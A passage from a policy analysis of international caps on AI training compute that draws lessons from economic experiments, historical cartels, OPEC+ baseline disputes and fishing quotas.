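The AI Futures Project accepts that the extra compute is dangerous and proposes that countries agree to mutually assured compute destruction. Each side would put its data centres where the other could destroy them. In Davidson's description, American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep running. If one side broke the deal, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy that side's data centres.

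This works only if countries detect violations very quickly. Davidson worries that even a few days might be too slow, because the cheater could finish its intelligence explosion or copy its models and algorithms elsewhere before losing its chips. The cheater could also use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring system.

The rival must then be able to destroy the compute. A cheater might prepare to defend its data centres with troops and secretly disable the mechanisms for switching off its chips. Davidson suggests banning a country's forces from anywhere near its own data centres. Having more than two powers would make this even harder. If Europe reached the frontier and placed some of its data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy the others.

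Davidson worries most that the rival might choose not to act. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that strikes first expects retaliation. Here the country that destroys a cheater's data centres expects to lose its own, so the fear of retaliation protects the cheater. To stop the cheater from quickly rebuilding, the rival would also have to destroy the cheater's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

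China would have its own reason to hesitate. By 2040 in the scenario, it has more than half as much compute as the United States. But the two countries' stored chips are still in the old ratio, so after mutual destruction China would have only a tenth as much as the United States. Under Gan's condition for a credible response, a country answers a violation only if doing so recovers enough strategic value to justify the added losses and risk. Destroying most of both economies could easily fail to meet that condition.

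Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction automatically. That would remove the hesitation but make a false alarm catastrophic. A critic of the AI Futures Project notes that radar can detect a missile launch, but governments would have to rely on experts who disagree about whether a dangerous AI project was under way. The critic also fears that a country might trigger the destruction for unrelated reasons, for example because its own economy depended less on chips.

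The plan gives governments no settled procedure for resolving disputes before they reach that point. A co-author replied to a critic that transparency and mutual vulnerability would still improve on the status quo, and that the group would accept a better structure if someone proposed one. That reply is reasonable, but a government deciding whether to put its economy at a rival's mercy would want the procedure first.

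### Freezing hardware instead

Davidson's alternative is to ban new chips and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. Far less compute would build up that could drive rapid AI progress if a pause ended, so governments could pause more safely. But larger models that reason in readable text may be safer than smaller ones that reason in an internal code people can't read. Software also leaks more easily than hardware, which would help secret projects.

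Forethought leaves open which approach is safer but leans towards starting with the freeze because it is easier to reverse. Governments can allow more chips later if software progress proves too dangerous, though building them takes time. If governments add chips first and then find they cannot monitor them, they have to persuade the owners to give up valuable data centres. The same reasoning favours starting a growth cap at a low rate, since raising the rate is much easier than removing chips already added under a higher one.

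### When in development a slowdown gains time

An extra year is worth more at some stages of AI development than at others. The AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time to come late, when AI is more dangerous but can also help with alignment research and governance. It argues that limiting research to a constant share of compute instead gains most of the time at low levels of capability. Larsen and Dean's proposed 15% limit is one such rule.

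Gan's scenario starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the first half of this capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three, because AI increasingly speeds up its own development. A rule that doubled the time spent at every level would add about 15 months to the first half but only about three to the second.

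A growth cap has the same weakness, because the delay it causes shrinks as algorithmic progress speeds up. But unlike a constant share, it becomes more restrictive over time. After five years of growth at 0.2 OOM a year instead of 0.4, installed compute would be a tenth of its uncapped level. By the AI Futures Project's estimate, an intelligence explosion that began then would be about five times slower. If the cap began at the same time as an 18-month explosion, it would only reduce compute to half its uncapped level by the end. The objection is therefore strongest against a cap that starts late, and against one that limits training runs but not installed compute.

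Slowing down late can also backfire if a rival does not slow down too. In Gan's simulations, the probability of a catastrophe is 80% when the follower races and the leader runs at full speed. If the leader alone adopts a monthly limit on risk, which mostly slows the final stages, the probability rises to 97% because the follower catches up when AI is most dangerous. If the leader instead spreads its delay more evenly, by limiting research to 5% of compute and using 25% for safety, the probability falls to 41%. The AI Futures Project also notes that time at low capability levels is useful if rivals can easily steal or copy the leader's models.

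Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), gives another reason to slow down early. It considers a lab that pauses for 12 months while its compute keeps growing. The lab faces some danger from its existing model during the pause, but afterward it spends less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels. In the example, a pause at the start lowers the total risk, while one that begins after about month 13 raises it because the lab's existing model is already too dangerous.

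In this calculation, compute overhang makes an early pause safer, contrary to the dry tinder objection. The result assumes doubling the speed of progress only doubles the monthly danger from training stronger models, so the total danger from that training stays the same. If people lose control more easily when events move quickly, passing through the dangerous levels faster could do more harm than good.

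## Experiments on baselines, ratchets and collusion

The game theory of growth limits assumes that parties plan several years ahead and notice how this year's choices affect next year's terms. Economists have tested parts of this assumption on students, factory managers and warehouse workers. The stakes were small compared with those in AI, but experimenters can change one rule at a time, which nobody can do with a treaty.

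### Holding back to avoid a harder target

Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, ran an experiment that recreated a problem from China's planned economy. The participants were students, and managers who had faced the problem at work. Some played firms and others played planners. A productive firm could earn more right away by producing a lot, but the planner would then know it was productive and could set a harder target.

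Many of the productive firms held back, but they learned to do so only gradually. Play never fully reached the outcome that theory predicts, in which productive and unproductive firms choose the same output and the planner cannot tell them apart. Raising the payments fivefold made participants more strategic from the start. Describing the game in terms of planners and managers instead of neutral words had a similar effect, but mainly on participants who were managers themselves, and it hardly changed what the students did. AI developers have much more money at stake and know their own business well, so they would probably learn to game a cap faster than students.

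Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, used real work instead of an abstract game. Their 229 participants at a Texas university filled envelopes for two ten-minute periods and earned 20 cents an envelope in the first. In one version, anyone who completed more than 29 envelopes in the first period earned only 10 cents an envelope in the second. In another, the rate fell for all seven people in a group if at least four of them completed more than 29. A third version added a three-minute private discussion before the group started work.

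| What set the second pay rate | Average output in the first period | Workers completing 29 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, the rate stayed at 20 cents | 34.6 | 24% |
| Each worker's own output | 29.4 | 71% |
| The group's output | 33.5 | 29% |
| The group's output, after a discussion | 31.7 | 53% |

Holding back was profitable even for the fastest workers. Someone who could complete 54 envelopes in the first period and 63 in the second would earn $17.10 by working at full speed, but $18.40 by stopping at 29 in the first period. When the rate depended on the group, each worker could hope that others would hold back, and almost nobody held back. Three minutes of talk restored much of the restraint, although nobody could see afterwards who had kept to the plan.

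A regulator that tightened a compute cap after reports of better algorithms could judge the industry as a whole instead of each developer. That would weaken the incentive to hide improvements, but there are only a few frontier developers, and they would have much longer than three minutes to agree to hide them. Developers would also lose less by hiding than the workers did, because they can still use an algorithm they keep quiet about, while a worker who stopped at 29 gave up pay for that period.

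Competition might reduce the ratchet effect. In an experiment by Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), which Cardella and Depew summarise, workers chose high or low output, and firms then chose how much to charge them for the job. Many able workers chose low output to avoid a higher charge later. When the experimenters introduced competition among workers or among firms, the effect almost disappeared.

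It is hard to see how a global growth cap could use this remedy. When firms compete for workers, one that punishes good work may lose the worker to another firm. A developer under a worldwide cap has no other regulator to go to, and if it had one, the cap would be weaker. Competition among developers could still help a little, because a developer that holds back a better model may lose customers, but the same pressure also makes developers race.

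The ratchet effect also depends on people expecting the regulator to tighten the terms. Cardella and Depew describe an experiment by Chaudhuri (1998) in which most participants revealed how productive they were. The participants who set the quotas seldom raised them after high output, so the others had little reason to hide their productivity. A regulator might therefore get more honest reports if it could promise not to use them against the developer who made them, though it would have to give up some control over effective compute.

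### When people miss the incentive

The largest experiments found almost no ratchet effect. Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023), in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, worked with a warehouse firm that randomly assigned new workers to a bonus scheme in which working fast now would raise the speed expected of them later. Among 1,294 workers, effort fell by a statistically insignificant 0.1%. A model of fully rational workers, fitted to the firm's data, predicted a fall of at least 5.5%.

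These workers did respond to money. Their effort had risen by 12.5% when the firm first added bonuses with fixed targets to their hourly wages. A second experiment, with 1,447 workers, ran for ten months, which gave them more time to learn from experience and from each other, but effort still fell by only 1.0%.

Abeler and colleagues then gave warehouse workers an online task with either a complex or a simple version of the scheme. Only 19% of workers with the complex version mentioned the effect on later pay when they described the best strategy, compared with 44% with the simple version. Workers with the simple version also put in very close to the effort that the rational model predicted. The response was stronger among people who did better on a short test of whether they look past an intuitive wrong answer.

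This fits the Chinese results, since people responded more when the game was easier to recognise or when the stakes were higher. It does not suggest that AI developers would overlook the incentive, because an own-history cap is a simple rule and a company spending billions on training can pay someone to work out what it rewards. But a manager at a large organisation whose bonus depends on this year's product may not care about the company's allowance in three years' time.

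Some evidence comes from large firms outside the laboratory. Japan once required televisions sold in a future year to be at least as energy efficient as the best model sold in a base year. Manufacturers responded by holding back on efficiency. Their own progress would set the technical standard they faced, so they resemble AI developers more closely than envelope workers do.

### Raising or lowering a baseline

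In these ratchet experiments, people held back because good performance brought harder terms. A cap based on a developer's own past compute instead encourages overuse, as do electricity rebates based on a customer's own past use.

*Residential customer response to real-time pricing* (Wolak, 2006) reports a randomised trial in which households in Anaheim, California, could earn rebates for using less electricity at critical times than they had used before. This scheme rewards real savings, but a household can also earn more by using extra electricity while the utility is measuring its baseline.

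A made-up example shows how strong that incentive can be. Suppose a utility sets a household's baseline at its average use over ten ordinary days. On twelve peak days, it then pays a rebate of three times the price of electricity for each unit the household uses below that baseline. One extra unit on an ordinary day raises the baseline by a tenth of a unit. The household collects a rebate on that tenth on each peak day, for a total of 3.6 times the cost of the extra unit, so it would profit even from wasting electricity on the ordinary days.

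Participants in American programmes that pay customers to cut their demand have manipulated their baselines in practice. The manipulation increased over time and was widespread among experienced participants, so programmes paid for reductions that had not happened. Bushnell, Hobbs and Wolak (2009), in *When It Comes to Demand Response, Is FERC Its Own Worst Enemy?*, warned that relying too heavily on baselines nobody can verify could crowd out genuine responses to price. (FERC is the federal energy regulator.)

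People also lower their performance when they gain from a low baseline. In a field experiment by Bellemare and Shearer (2015; also summarised by Cardella and Depew), workers at a tree-planting firm could get a higher future rate per tree if their productivity in a trial period was low enough, and they planted less during the trial. Like the households, they knew when they were being measured and could change the result themselves.

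This supports setting a compute cap's baseline at a date that has already passed. Averaging several years of use would help less than it might seem to, because each extra unit of compute would add only a fraction of a unit to each year's allowance, but would do so for several years.

Electricity researchers can run randomised trials that compare households offered rebates with similar households that were not, to separate real savings from inflated baselines. AI regulators would have no comparable group to show how much compute a developer would have used without the cap, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and all of them would be under the same cap.

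### Danger points that nobody can locate

A ceiling avoids the problem of individual baselines if everyone agrees which level is too dangerous to pass. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens when people don't know where that level is. In their experiments, designed with climate negotiations in mind, each member of a group decided how much money to contribute to a common effort. If the total fell short of a threshold, everyone suffered a large loss.

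Most groups reached the threshold when players knew what it was, but groups almost always fell short when players knew only a wide range in which it lay, even though they could propose targets and pledge contributions beforehand. Uncertainty about the size of the loss mattered much less. In later experiments, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range. Groups often avoided the catastrophe when the range was narrow enough, but cooperation collapsed once the range passed a certain width.

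Suppose, for example, that five countries must together give up 100 units of something valuable to avoid a catastrophe in which each would lose 50. If four of them have given up 80 in total, the fifth will give up the last 20 to avoid losing 50. Each country's contribution is decisive, so the danger gives them all enough reason to keep the agreement, provided that each trusts the others to do their part.

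Now suppose the required total is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150 units. Within that range, each additional unit contributed lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction is worth half a unit to the country that contributes and two and a half units to the five countries together. Each country would therefore rather leave contributing to the others, although all five would be better off if they all contributed. In general, if the range is W units wide, a country that would lose D units in the catastrophe gains D/W units from each unit contributed. Contributing is in its own interest only if W is smaller than D, which is 50 units here.

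Uncertainty about how much training compute is dangerous is probably above that line. The two fixed ceilings discussed earlier differ by a factor of a thousand, and better algorithms keep moving the danger point. A government told that 10^26 FLOP is dangerous may reasonably doubt that 1.1 × 10^26 is much worse. Fear of crossing the danger point is therefore unlikely to hold a ceiling in place by itself.

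Negotiators can still choose a ceiling that is easy to recognise and agree to punish anyone who exceeds it. Everyone would then know when punishment applies, even if the dangerous level remained unknown. The players in Barrett and Dannenberg's main experiments could not enforce their pledges in this way, so the results are a reason to doubt unenforced ceilings more than ceilings in general.

The experiments do not test growth caps either. The players had to contribute enough to stay out of danger, whereas parties to a growth cap keep moving towards any danger point at an agreed pace. Moving slowly might let the parties notice warning signs and stop in time, but the players had no such signs. In a closer test, groups would choose how fast to grow and receive unreliable warnings, and the experimenters would record whether they stopped when warned.

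### Cooperation in growing and shrinking markets

The repeated games discussed earlier predict that growth helps cooperation. *Collusion in growing and shrinking markets* (2009), by Klaus Abbink and Jordi Brandts, tested this prediction and found the opposite.

The participants played paired firms that competed on price. Demand grew at a constant rate in one version and shrank at a constant rate in the other. The shrinking market offered the same opportunities for profit as the growing one, but in reverse order. The experimenters also made the best joint price obvious, so a pair could not fail to collude merely because it had trouble finding that price.

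Collusion was significantly greater in the shrinking markets. Abbink and Brandts suggest that the prospect of rapidly declining profits discourages firms from cheating. The timing of profits may matter too. If a market shrinks by 20% a round for five rounds, the first two rounds provide 54% of the total profit, compared with 27% if the same market runs in reverse. Players in a shrinking market therefore have more reason to cooperate from the start, and pairs that do so may find it easier to continue.

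The result weakens the argument that the rising benefits of a growth cap would make it easier to keep than a ceiling. It does not reverse that argument, because the participants played in pairs for modest sums and could not affect whether demand grew or shrank, whereas some of the future benefits of a growth cap exist only if the parties keep cooperating. Governments may also calculate future gains more carefully than laboratory participants do. But if people pay most attention to what they can lose now, a cap should offer something valuable in its first years, such as access to a rival's safety research, instead of relying on gains a decade away.

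People may also need a lot of practice to cooperate. Friedman, Huck and colleagues ran markets in which two or three firms chose how much to produce. For the first 50 rounds the firms competed fiercely, as in earlier studies, but then they began to cut production. After about 100 rounds they had often reached the level at which no firm could gain by changing its output alone, and they kept cutting. Pairs ended up close to full collusion, and groups of three moved much of the way towards it, even though the experimenters had chosen a market where cheating was unusually tempting.

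Shorter experiments may therefore understate how much cooperation is possible in the long run. But AI developers do not have that many rounds. Fifty rounds would take 50 years if the parties to a cap compared their compute use annually, or about four years if they reported it monthly. Governments can also negotiate openly, so they may need fewer rounds than players who had to learn from the market.

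## The record of cartels

A cartel is a group of producers who agree to limit output, fix prices or divide up customers. Its members risk their businesses for years, while players in a laboratory market compete for modest sums. Like governments under a growth cap, cartel members rarely have a court to enforce their agreement.

### How long cartels last and what ends them

Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, compared statistical studies of cartels from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The average duration ranged from 3.7 to 10 years across samples. Many individual cartels collapsed within a year, but some lasted for decades, and the De Beers diamond cartel lasted about a century before its first breakdown.

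Some of the variation comes from how researchers count cartels. The study with the lowest average counted an agreement as a new cartel if its members restructured it after an important member left or joined. The highest average comes from Japanese export cartels, which the Japanese state actively supported. That is mildly encouraging for an agreement backed by governments, but no government has authority over the United States and China as the Japanese state had over those firms.

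A later study, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010), examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven. Almost 80% ended when antitrust authorities intervened, sometimes because a member had confessed in return for amnesty.

| What ended the cartel | Average duration (years) |
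|---|---|
| A member's application for amnesty | 10.3 |
| Evidence from the investigation of another cartel | 8.8 |
| An investigation that began in another way, such as with a whistleblower | 8.2 |
| Cheating by members | 7.7 |
| Growth of producers outside the cartel | 6.4 |

Only six of the 81 broke up mainly because members cheated. Many others tolerated a little cheating for years. The 2006 survey likewise found that cheating only occasionally destroys cartels. Cartels have more trouble with new competitors and with renegotiating the agreement when conditions change.

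These figures come mostly from cartels that were caught. Prosecutors may never notice a cartel that falls apart within months, and leaving out such cartels makes the average too high. Cartels that stay hidden are also missing from the sample, and if the best-hidden cartels are also the most stable, the average is too low. Prosecution also ended some cartels that might have continued. Studies of legal cartels avoid part of this problem, but their averages vary just as much, from 3.7 years for international cartels between the world wars to ten years for the Japanese ones.

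One third of the convicted cartels that survived beyond five years also survived beyond ten, which means that about one in five ended each year. With that risk and an interest rate of 5%, at most four equal parties could cooperate under the repeated-game condition without growth. Yet these cartels had 7.4 members on average, and no statistical study has found that the number of members affects how long a cartel lasts. The theory may exaggerate a cheater's gain, since few firms could take a whole market in a year. Firms may also form large cartels only where cooperation looks easy, or where a trade association can run them.

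Again contrary to the theory, rapid growth in an industry tends to destabilise cartels, according to the 2006 survey. Japanese export cartels did not last as long where demand grew faster. One study in the survey found collusion most likely in markets with moderate growth, perhaps because very fast growth creates uncertainty and attracts newcomers. AI compute sales grow about 2.5-fold a year, which would be extraordinary in chemicals or steel.

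Members had several ways to enforce their agreements. Four fifths of the 81 cartels exchanged figures on sales, production or prices, and the same share assigned territories or customers to particular members. About a third had agreed in advance how a firm that sold too much would compensate the others, and these cartels were significantly less likely to break up on their own. Only 19% actually punished members, and these cartels were more likely to break up.

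That does not mean that punishing cheaters destroys cartels. The threat of retaliation was nearly universal, and firms often carried it out because they disagreed about the terms. In a cartel of insulated heating pipe makers, for example, the Danish producer Løgstør rejected the terms proposed by the market leader, ABB. Prices in major markets fell by 20% in the fight that followed, but the producers kept meeting. Countries under a growth cap would find it harder to keep such a fight limited, because a few months of unrestricted training could produce models that nobody can take back.

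Cartels also mostly divide profits, so a firm that loses out one year can be paid back the next. No member of the pipe cartel had to fear that a rival with a secret factory would gain permanent control of the industry, let alone of other countries. So a cartel's tolerance of small violations is a poor guide to how a government would react to a rival's hidden training run.

The consequences of a breakdown also differ. When a price cartel collapses, customers pay less, but if a compute cap collapsed, developers could use all their available compute at once. Suppose a cap lasted seven years, the median for these cartels, and allowed training runs to grow by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year while installed compute grew by 0.4. The ratio of available to permitted compute would then be 25 times as high as at the start.

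### Vitamins and lysine

The vitamins cartel of the 1990s comes closest to a growth cap. Thirteen companies eventually took part, led by Hoffmann-La Roche of Switzerland. They fixed each producer's share of the market and let yearly volumes rise in line with expected demand. The European Commission described the aim as freezing shares at their 1988 level, according to the Mises Institute, a free-market think tank that defends the companies.

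If demand grows by 5%, a fixed share lets every producer sell 5% more, so the rule works like a cap on each producer's growth from its own past sales, with the same rate for everyone. Because shares were based on a completed year, producers had little room to inflate their baselines. But the cartel only had to divide the growth that customers wanted at its prices. A compute cap would have to hold total growth below what customers are willing to pay for, which gives each party more to gain by breaking it.

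The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 21 November 2001* (2003), which Levenstein and Suslow quote, describes the rules for over-selling. A vitamin A producer running ahead of its quota had to "slow down" so that the others could catch up. If it was still well ahead at the end of the year, it had to buy vitamins from the producers that had fallen short.

Suppose two producers each have a quota of 1,000 tonnes, and one sells 1,050 while the other sells 950. The first then buys 50 tonnes from the second, which brings the second's sales up to its full quota. The first can resell those 50 tonnes the following year, but they count toward its next quota, so it has gained little more than some customers for a few months. The members also didn't have to agree on how much profit the second had lost, or on whether the first had cheated or merely misjudged demand.

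This system needs sales figures during the year as well as at its end. Members could check some of these figures against public sources. Takeda was the only member making vitamin B2 in Japan, so Roche could follow its foreign sales in the Japanese government's export statistics. Monitoring a few chip factories and large data centres could provide a similar check on compute.

Compensation would suit small overruns under a compute cap, especially since inspectors may be able to measure a training run only to within a factor of two. A developer that went 10% over its limit could accept a smaller allowance next time or give rivals some of its computing time. After a large violation, though, the developer would still have the model, and deleting it would not erase what the developer had learned from training it.

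Members cheated, particularly on vitamin B2, but Chinese producers outside the agreement did more damage. Their share of the world market for vitamin B6 rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993. According to Roche, the members had recognised by the first half of 1994 that their agreement was no longer viable. Chinese exports were also the main reason the B1 and B2 cartels ended.

Prosecutors ended the remaining agreements. An American grand jury subpoenaed Roche's US subsidiary in May 1998, and a year later the authorities charged Roche and its German rival BASF. The agreement on B6 lasted only a few years, while parts of the wider cartel held for most of the decade under nearly the same rules, because outsiders could enter the B6 market more easily.

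A newcomer to frontier AI would have a harder time expanding as fast as the Chinese vitamin makers did, because it needs chips that only a few companies can make. If those companies' governments joined the cap, they could block chip sales to countries that stayed out. But this would not stop an outsider from catching up through better algorithms or distillation.

The behavior of Rhône-Poulenc, a French member of the vitamins cartel, fits the theory well. While under indictment over vitamins, it confessed to fixing the price of methionine, an animal feed additive, in exchange for leniency. Monsanto, a large producer, had refused to join the methionine cartel, which no longer had much effect on prices. Rhône-Poulenc did not disclose another of its cartels, in methylglucamine, which was still effective and whose two members controlled the entire world market.

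Producers of lysine, another feed additive, agreed easily on a common price but struggled to find sales quotas that satisfied every member of their cartel. Dividing the total would probably be the hard part for compute too, because an equal growth rate preserves very unequal shares. The lysine cartel ended in 1995, after Mark Whitacre of the American producer Archer Daniels Midland had cooperated with the FBI.

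Whitacre's role also points to an advantage of a public agreement. An employee who talks to the authorities can destroy a secret cartel, so its members want even honest staff to keep quiet. Under a treaty, an employee who reports a hidden training run would help enforce it, and governments could protect and reward such employees.

### Norwegian cement and quotas tied to capacity

Cement producers in Norway had little opportunity to cheat, because a common sales office set each firm's home sales according to its share of total production capacity. The cartel did not limit capacity, and firms exported any output above their home quota at the world price.

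A firm could therefore win a larger share of the profitable home market by building more capacity than it needed. Steen and Sørgard, in *Semicollusion in the Norwegian Cement Market*, tested this explanation on data from 1927 to 1982. They found that the quota rule best explained the rapid rise in capacity and exports between 1956 and 1967, late in the price cartel's life. Another study of the same cartel, *On the workings of a cartel*, found that the rule led firms to overproduce and to export cement below the cost of making an additional tonne.

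A simple model shows how large the waste can be. Let R be the yearly profit from the home market, K the industry's total capacity and k the capacity of one firm. Let c be the yearly cost of a unit of capacity, minus what the firm earns from exporting its output. The firm then makes

R·k/K − c·k

If there are n identical firms and each chooses the capacity that is best for itself, total capacity is

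K = R(n − 1)/(n·c)

and the firms together spend R(n − 1)/n on it. Two firms waste half the home profit in this way, and five waste four fifths. All of them would be better off if they built less, but a firm that cut back alone would lose quota to the others. This is a deliberately bare model in which the firms already have enough capacity to supply the home market. The Norwegian firms need not have wasted as much.

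The same thing could happen if a compute agreement divided permitted training compute in proportion to installed chips. Developers would buy chips to increase their training allowance, whether or not they had any other use for them. The rule would still seem natural, because inspectors can count chips and the largest allowances would go to the countries that already have the most chips.

The problem would be worse with AI chips than it was with cement, because owners can earn income from chips by renting them out or using them to run existing models. That income lowers c, and in the model halving c doubles total capacity. Extra chips are also dangerous in a way that unused cement kilns were not, because they add to the compute overhang and shorten the response window. A rule meant to divide a safe amount of training would therefore make the whole agreement less safe.

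Negotiators could avoid this by dividing allowances according to chips installed on a past date, or by limiting installed compute as well as training. Auctioned permits would also work, since a developer would gain nothing by owning chips it had no permit to train on. None of these fixes requires better inspection. The Norwegian sales office could see exactly what each firm sold, but firms still built too much capacity because the rule rewarded them for it.

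### OPEC's quotas and its members' reserves

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) resembles an arms agreement more than a price-fixing ring does. Its members are governments that meet openly and pursue political aims as well as profit. Levenstein and Suslow leave state-run cartels out of their statistics for this reason. OPEC was founded in 1960 but did not adopt formal production quotas until 1982.

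In a summary for Good Authority, the political scientist Jeff Colgan reports that OPEC members have exceeded those quotas 96% of the time. Countries that joined OPEC did not slow their production, and changes in quotas did not usually lead to changes in output. In *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, Colgan concluded from four such tests that OPEC has little or no effect on how much its members produce. He argues that the belief in OPEC as a cartel survives because it is politically useful.

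Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that a statistically insignificant effect is not the same as no effect. He also suggested that OPEC membership might lower production by reducing investment. A country that has decided to hold back production has less reason to attract oil companies, so it may end up with less capacity, and Colgan's methods would miss that. Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2017), in *Market Power, Production (Mis)Allocation and OPEC*, used detailed data on the world's oil production from 1970 to 2014 to estimate that OPEC's market power had shifted output from cheap fields to expensive ones, at a cost of $105 billion to $163 billion. That would be hard to explain if OPEC members had never held back production.

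The two sets of findings are compatible. A country that would pump ten million barrels a day without a quota might receive a quota of eight million and pump nine million. It would violate the quota every day but still produce less than it would have without one. The number of violations is therefore a poor measure of restraint unless one also knows how large they are and how much the country would otherwise have produced.

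For the same reason, a compute cap could be widely violated and still cause some delay. Suppose training compute would grow by 0.4 OOM a year without a cap, the cap allows 0.2, and everyone cheats and grows by 0.3. If algorithms did not improve, a capability level that requires two OOMs more compute would arrive after 6.7 years, compared with five without a cap and ten with full compliance. Habitual violations would also make it harder to recognise a serious one. This matters more for AI than for oil, because Saudi Arabia can respond to overproduction after several months by pumping more itself, while a country under a compute cap may not have that long to respond.

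There is also a long-running dispute over whether OPEC members gamed their baselines. In the 1980s, several of the largest producers sharply raised their declared oil reserves while members were discussing reserves as one basis for quotas. Critics suspected them of competing for larger quotas, because they had not made comparable discoveries. Defenders replied that foreign oil companies had understated the reserves before governments took over the fields. Both could be partly right, and the governments did not publish the field-by-field data that would have settled the dispute.

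A government can declare a larger figure without building anything, whereas a Norwegian cement firm had to build something. Declarations of chips are easier to check than declarations of oil reserves, because inspectors can ask to see the chips, while geologists can only estimate what is underground. A country that had claimed 100,000 chips it did not own would later have to explain to inspectors where they had gone.

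### OPEC+ and its baselines

OPEC now sets production targets with Russia and other exporters as OPEC+. The group has 21 members as of December 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* (2026). The United Arab Emirates, a member of OPEC for decades, left in May. Seven countries, including Saudi Arabia, Russia and Iraq, also coordinate voluntary output changes beyond the wider group's targets.

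Each member has a baseline from which the group calculates its target. On 30 November 2025, ministers agreed that from 2027 the baselines would be based on an outside estimate of how much each country can produce over a sustained period. MEES (2025), an oil industry newsletter, called the agreement historic. The American consultancy DeGolyer and MacNaughton was to carry out most of the assessments between January and September 2026.

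Politics affected even the choice of assessor. Argus, which reports on energy prices, wrote that a firm from outside the United States would assess Russia and Venezuela, which were under sanctions. Iran's figure would be outside observers' estimate of its average output from August to October 2026, rather than a capacity assessment of this kind.

Iran's rule encourages baseline gaming. If its target followed its measured capacity one for one, each extra barrel it pumped during those 92 days would allow it almost four extra barrels over the following year. The rule could also leave a country at war, as Iran was, with a baseline far below its peacetime capacity. A short measurement period known in advance can cause both problems, and so could setting a compute baseline from one quarter's training.

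Other members also disputed the outside assessments. These put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day, according to *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026). Iraq considered this too low, and Kazakhstan made the same complaint about its own figure. *Iraq considers suspending Opec membership* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Iraq wanted a quota of 5.9 million. The difference of a million barrels a day would be worth about $33 billion a year at late November's oil price of around $91 a barrel, if Iraq could pump it and the price held.

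Iraq's objections delayed the decision when ministers met on 29 November 2026. The ministers left the existing targets unchanged. Delegates said these would apply through the first quarter of 2027, but the group's statement listed no quotas for the new year. Some members will hold more talks with the consultants by the end of March. The group intends to use the capacity findings to set later targets at its next meeting in June, or earlier if market conditions allow.

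Sources told Reuters that Iraq was considering suspending its OPEC membership or leaving. The Iraqi oil ministry denied this later the same day and called its position on the assessment "purely technical" (Ya Libnan, *Iraq denies intention to suspend OPEC membership, Reuters*, 2026). American officials had encouraged Iraq's prime minister that summer to consider leaving, while ExxonMobil and Chevron were planning new investments in the country. In *OPEC Takes An Indefinite Breather* (2026), the oil analyst Rory Johnston called the capacity estimate Iraq wanted unreasonably high and argued that OPEC+ should estimate capacity more often.

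More frequent estimates would keep the targets realistic, but each one would reopen the argument about shares. Capacity-based baselines reward new wells, much as the Norwegian rule rewarded new cement capacity. A member that expects another assessment in a few years has a reason to drill now, even if it must leave the wells idle until then.

An expert assessment can narrow a dispute over facts, such as how much a field can produce, but it cannot settle how much each government deserves. The negotiators in Plan A would face that question over robots and compute, and a country with a large programme could threaten to leave, as Iraq reportedly did. The threat would be more serious from the United States or China, because a cap on frontier training could not survive if either left, whereas OPEC+ carried on without the Emirates.

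When OPEC+ talks failed, members could simply leave their production targets unchanged. Under a growth cap, however, allowances keep rising during a deadlock, so a party that expects to lose from new baselines can keep expanding for as long as it delays them. The agreement can prevent this by freezing every allowance until the parties settle the dispute.

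## The record of fishing quotas

Fishing nations argue over shares as much as oil producers do, but scientists estimate how much they can safely take in total. Fisheries managers use that estimate to set a total allowable catch, the most that all crews together may take of one kind of fish in an area. If managers set only a total, each crew has to catch what it can before the fleet reaches the limit and the season closes. Many managers therefore divide the total into individual quotas, or catch shares. A crew with 2% of a 10,000-tonne total can land its 200 tonnes when it chooses, and in many fisheries it can sell or lease that right.

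A total allowable catch is a ceiling that managers revise regularly. It comes close to a growth cap when they also limit how much it can change from year to year.

### Individual quotas and the race to fish

*Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008), the best-known study of catch shares, examined catch records from 11,135 fisheries between 1950 and 2003, including 121 that had adopted individual quotas. It counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when it caught less than a tenth of its record catch. By 2003, about 27% of the world's fisheries had collapsed by this definition, but collapse was about half as common in fisheries with individual quotas as in the rest.

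Many of the quota fisheries were in places such as Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia, which might have managed their fish well anyway. Costello and colleagues tried to correct for this by matching quota fisheries with others in similar ecosystems or for related species. With matching, the estimated reduction in the probability of collapse from individual quotas fell from 13.7 percentage points in a simple regression to about seven, plus roughly half a point for each further year under quotas. That yearly gain was about enough to cancel the worldwide upward trend in collapses.

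Catches are a poor guide to how many fish are left. If managers cut a quota to let a stock recover, the smaller catch can make a well-run fishery look as if it has collapsed. Costello and colleagues would have preferred to measure stocks, but no worldwide database of them existed. Governments also often introduce tighter total limits and better monitoring along with individual quotas, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. Later comparisons that used estimates of fish populations have found steadier catches under individual quotas more consistently than larger stocks.

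There is better evidence that individual quotas slow the race to fish. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, compared American fisheries that adopted catch shares with similar ones that did not, and found that catch shares made fishing seasons longer on average. Sea Grant's *Research highlight* (2017) notes some exceptions among fisheries that catch several species. Crews there sometimes hurried to catch the less valuable fish first so they could take their time over the valuable ones.

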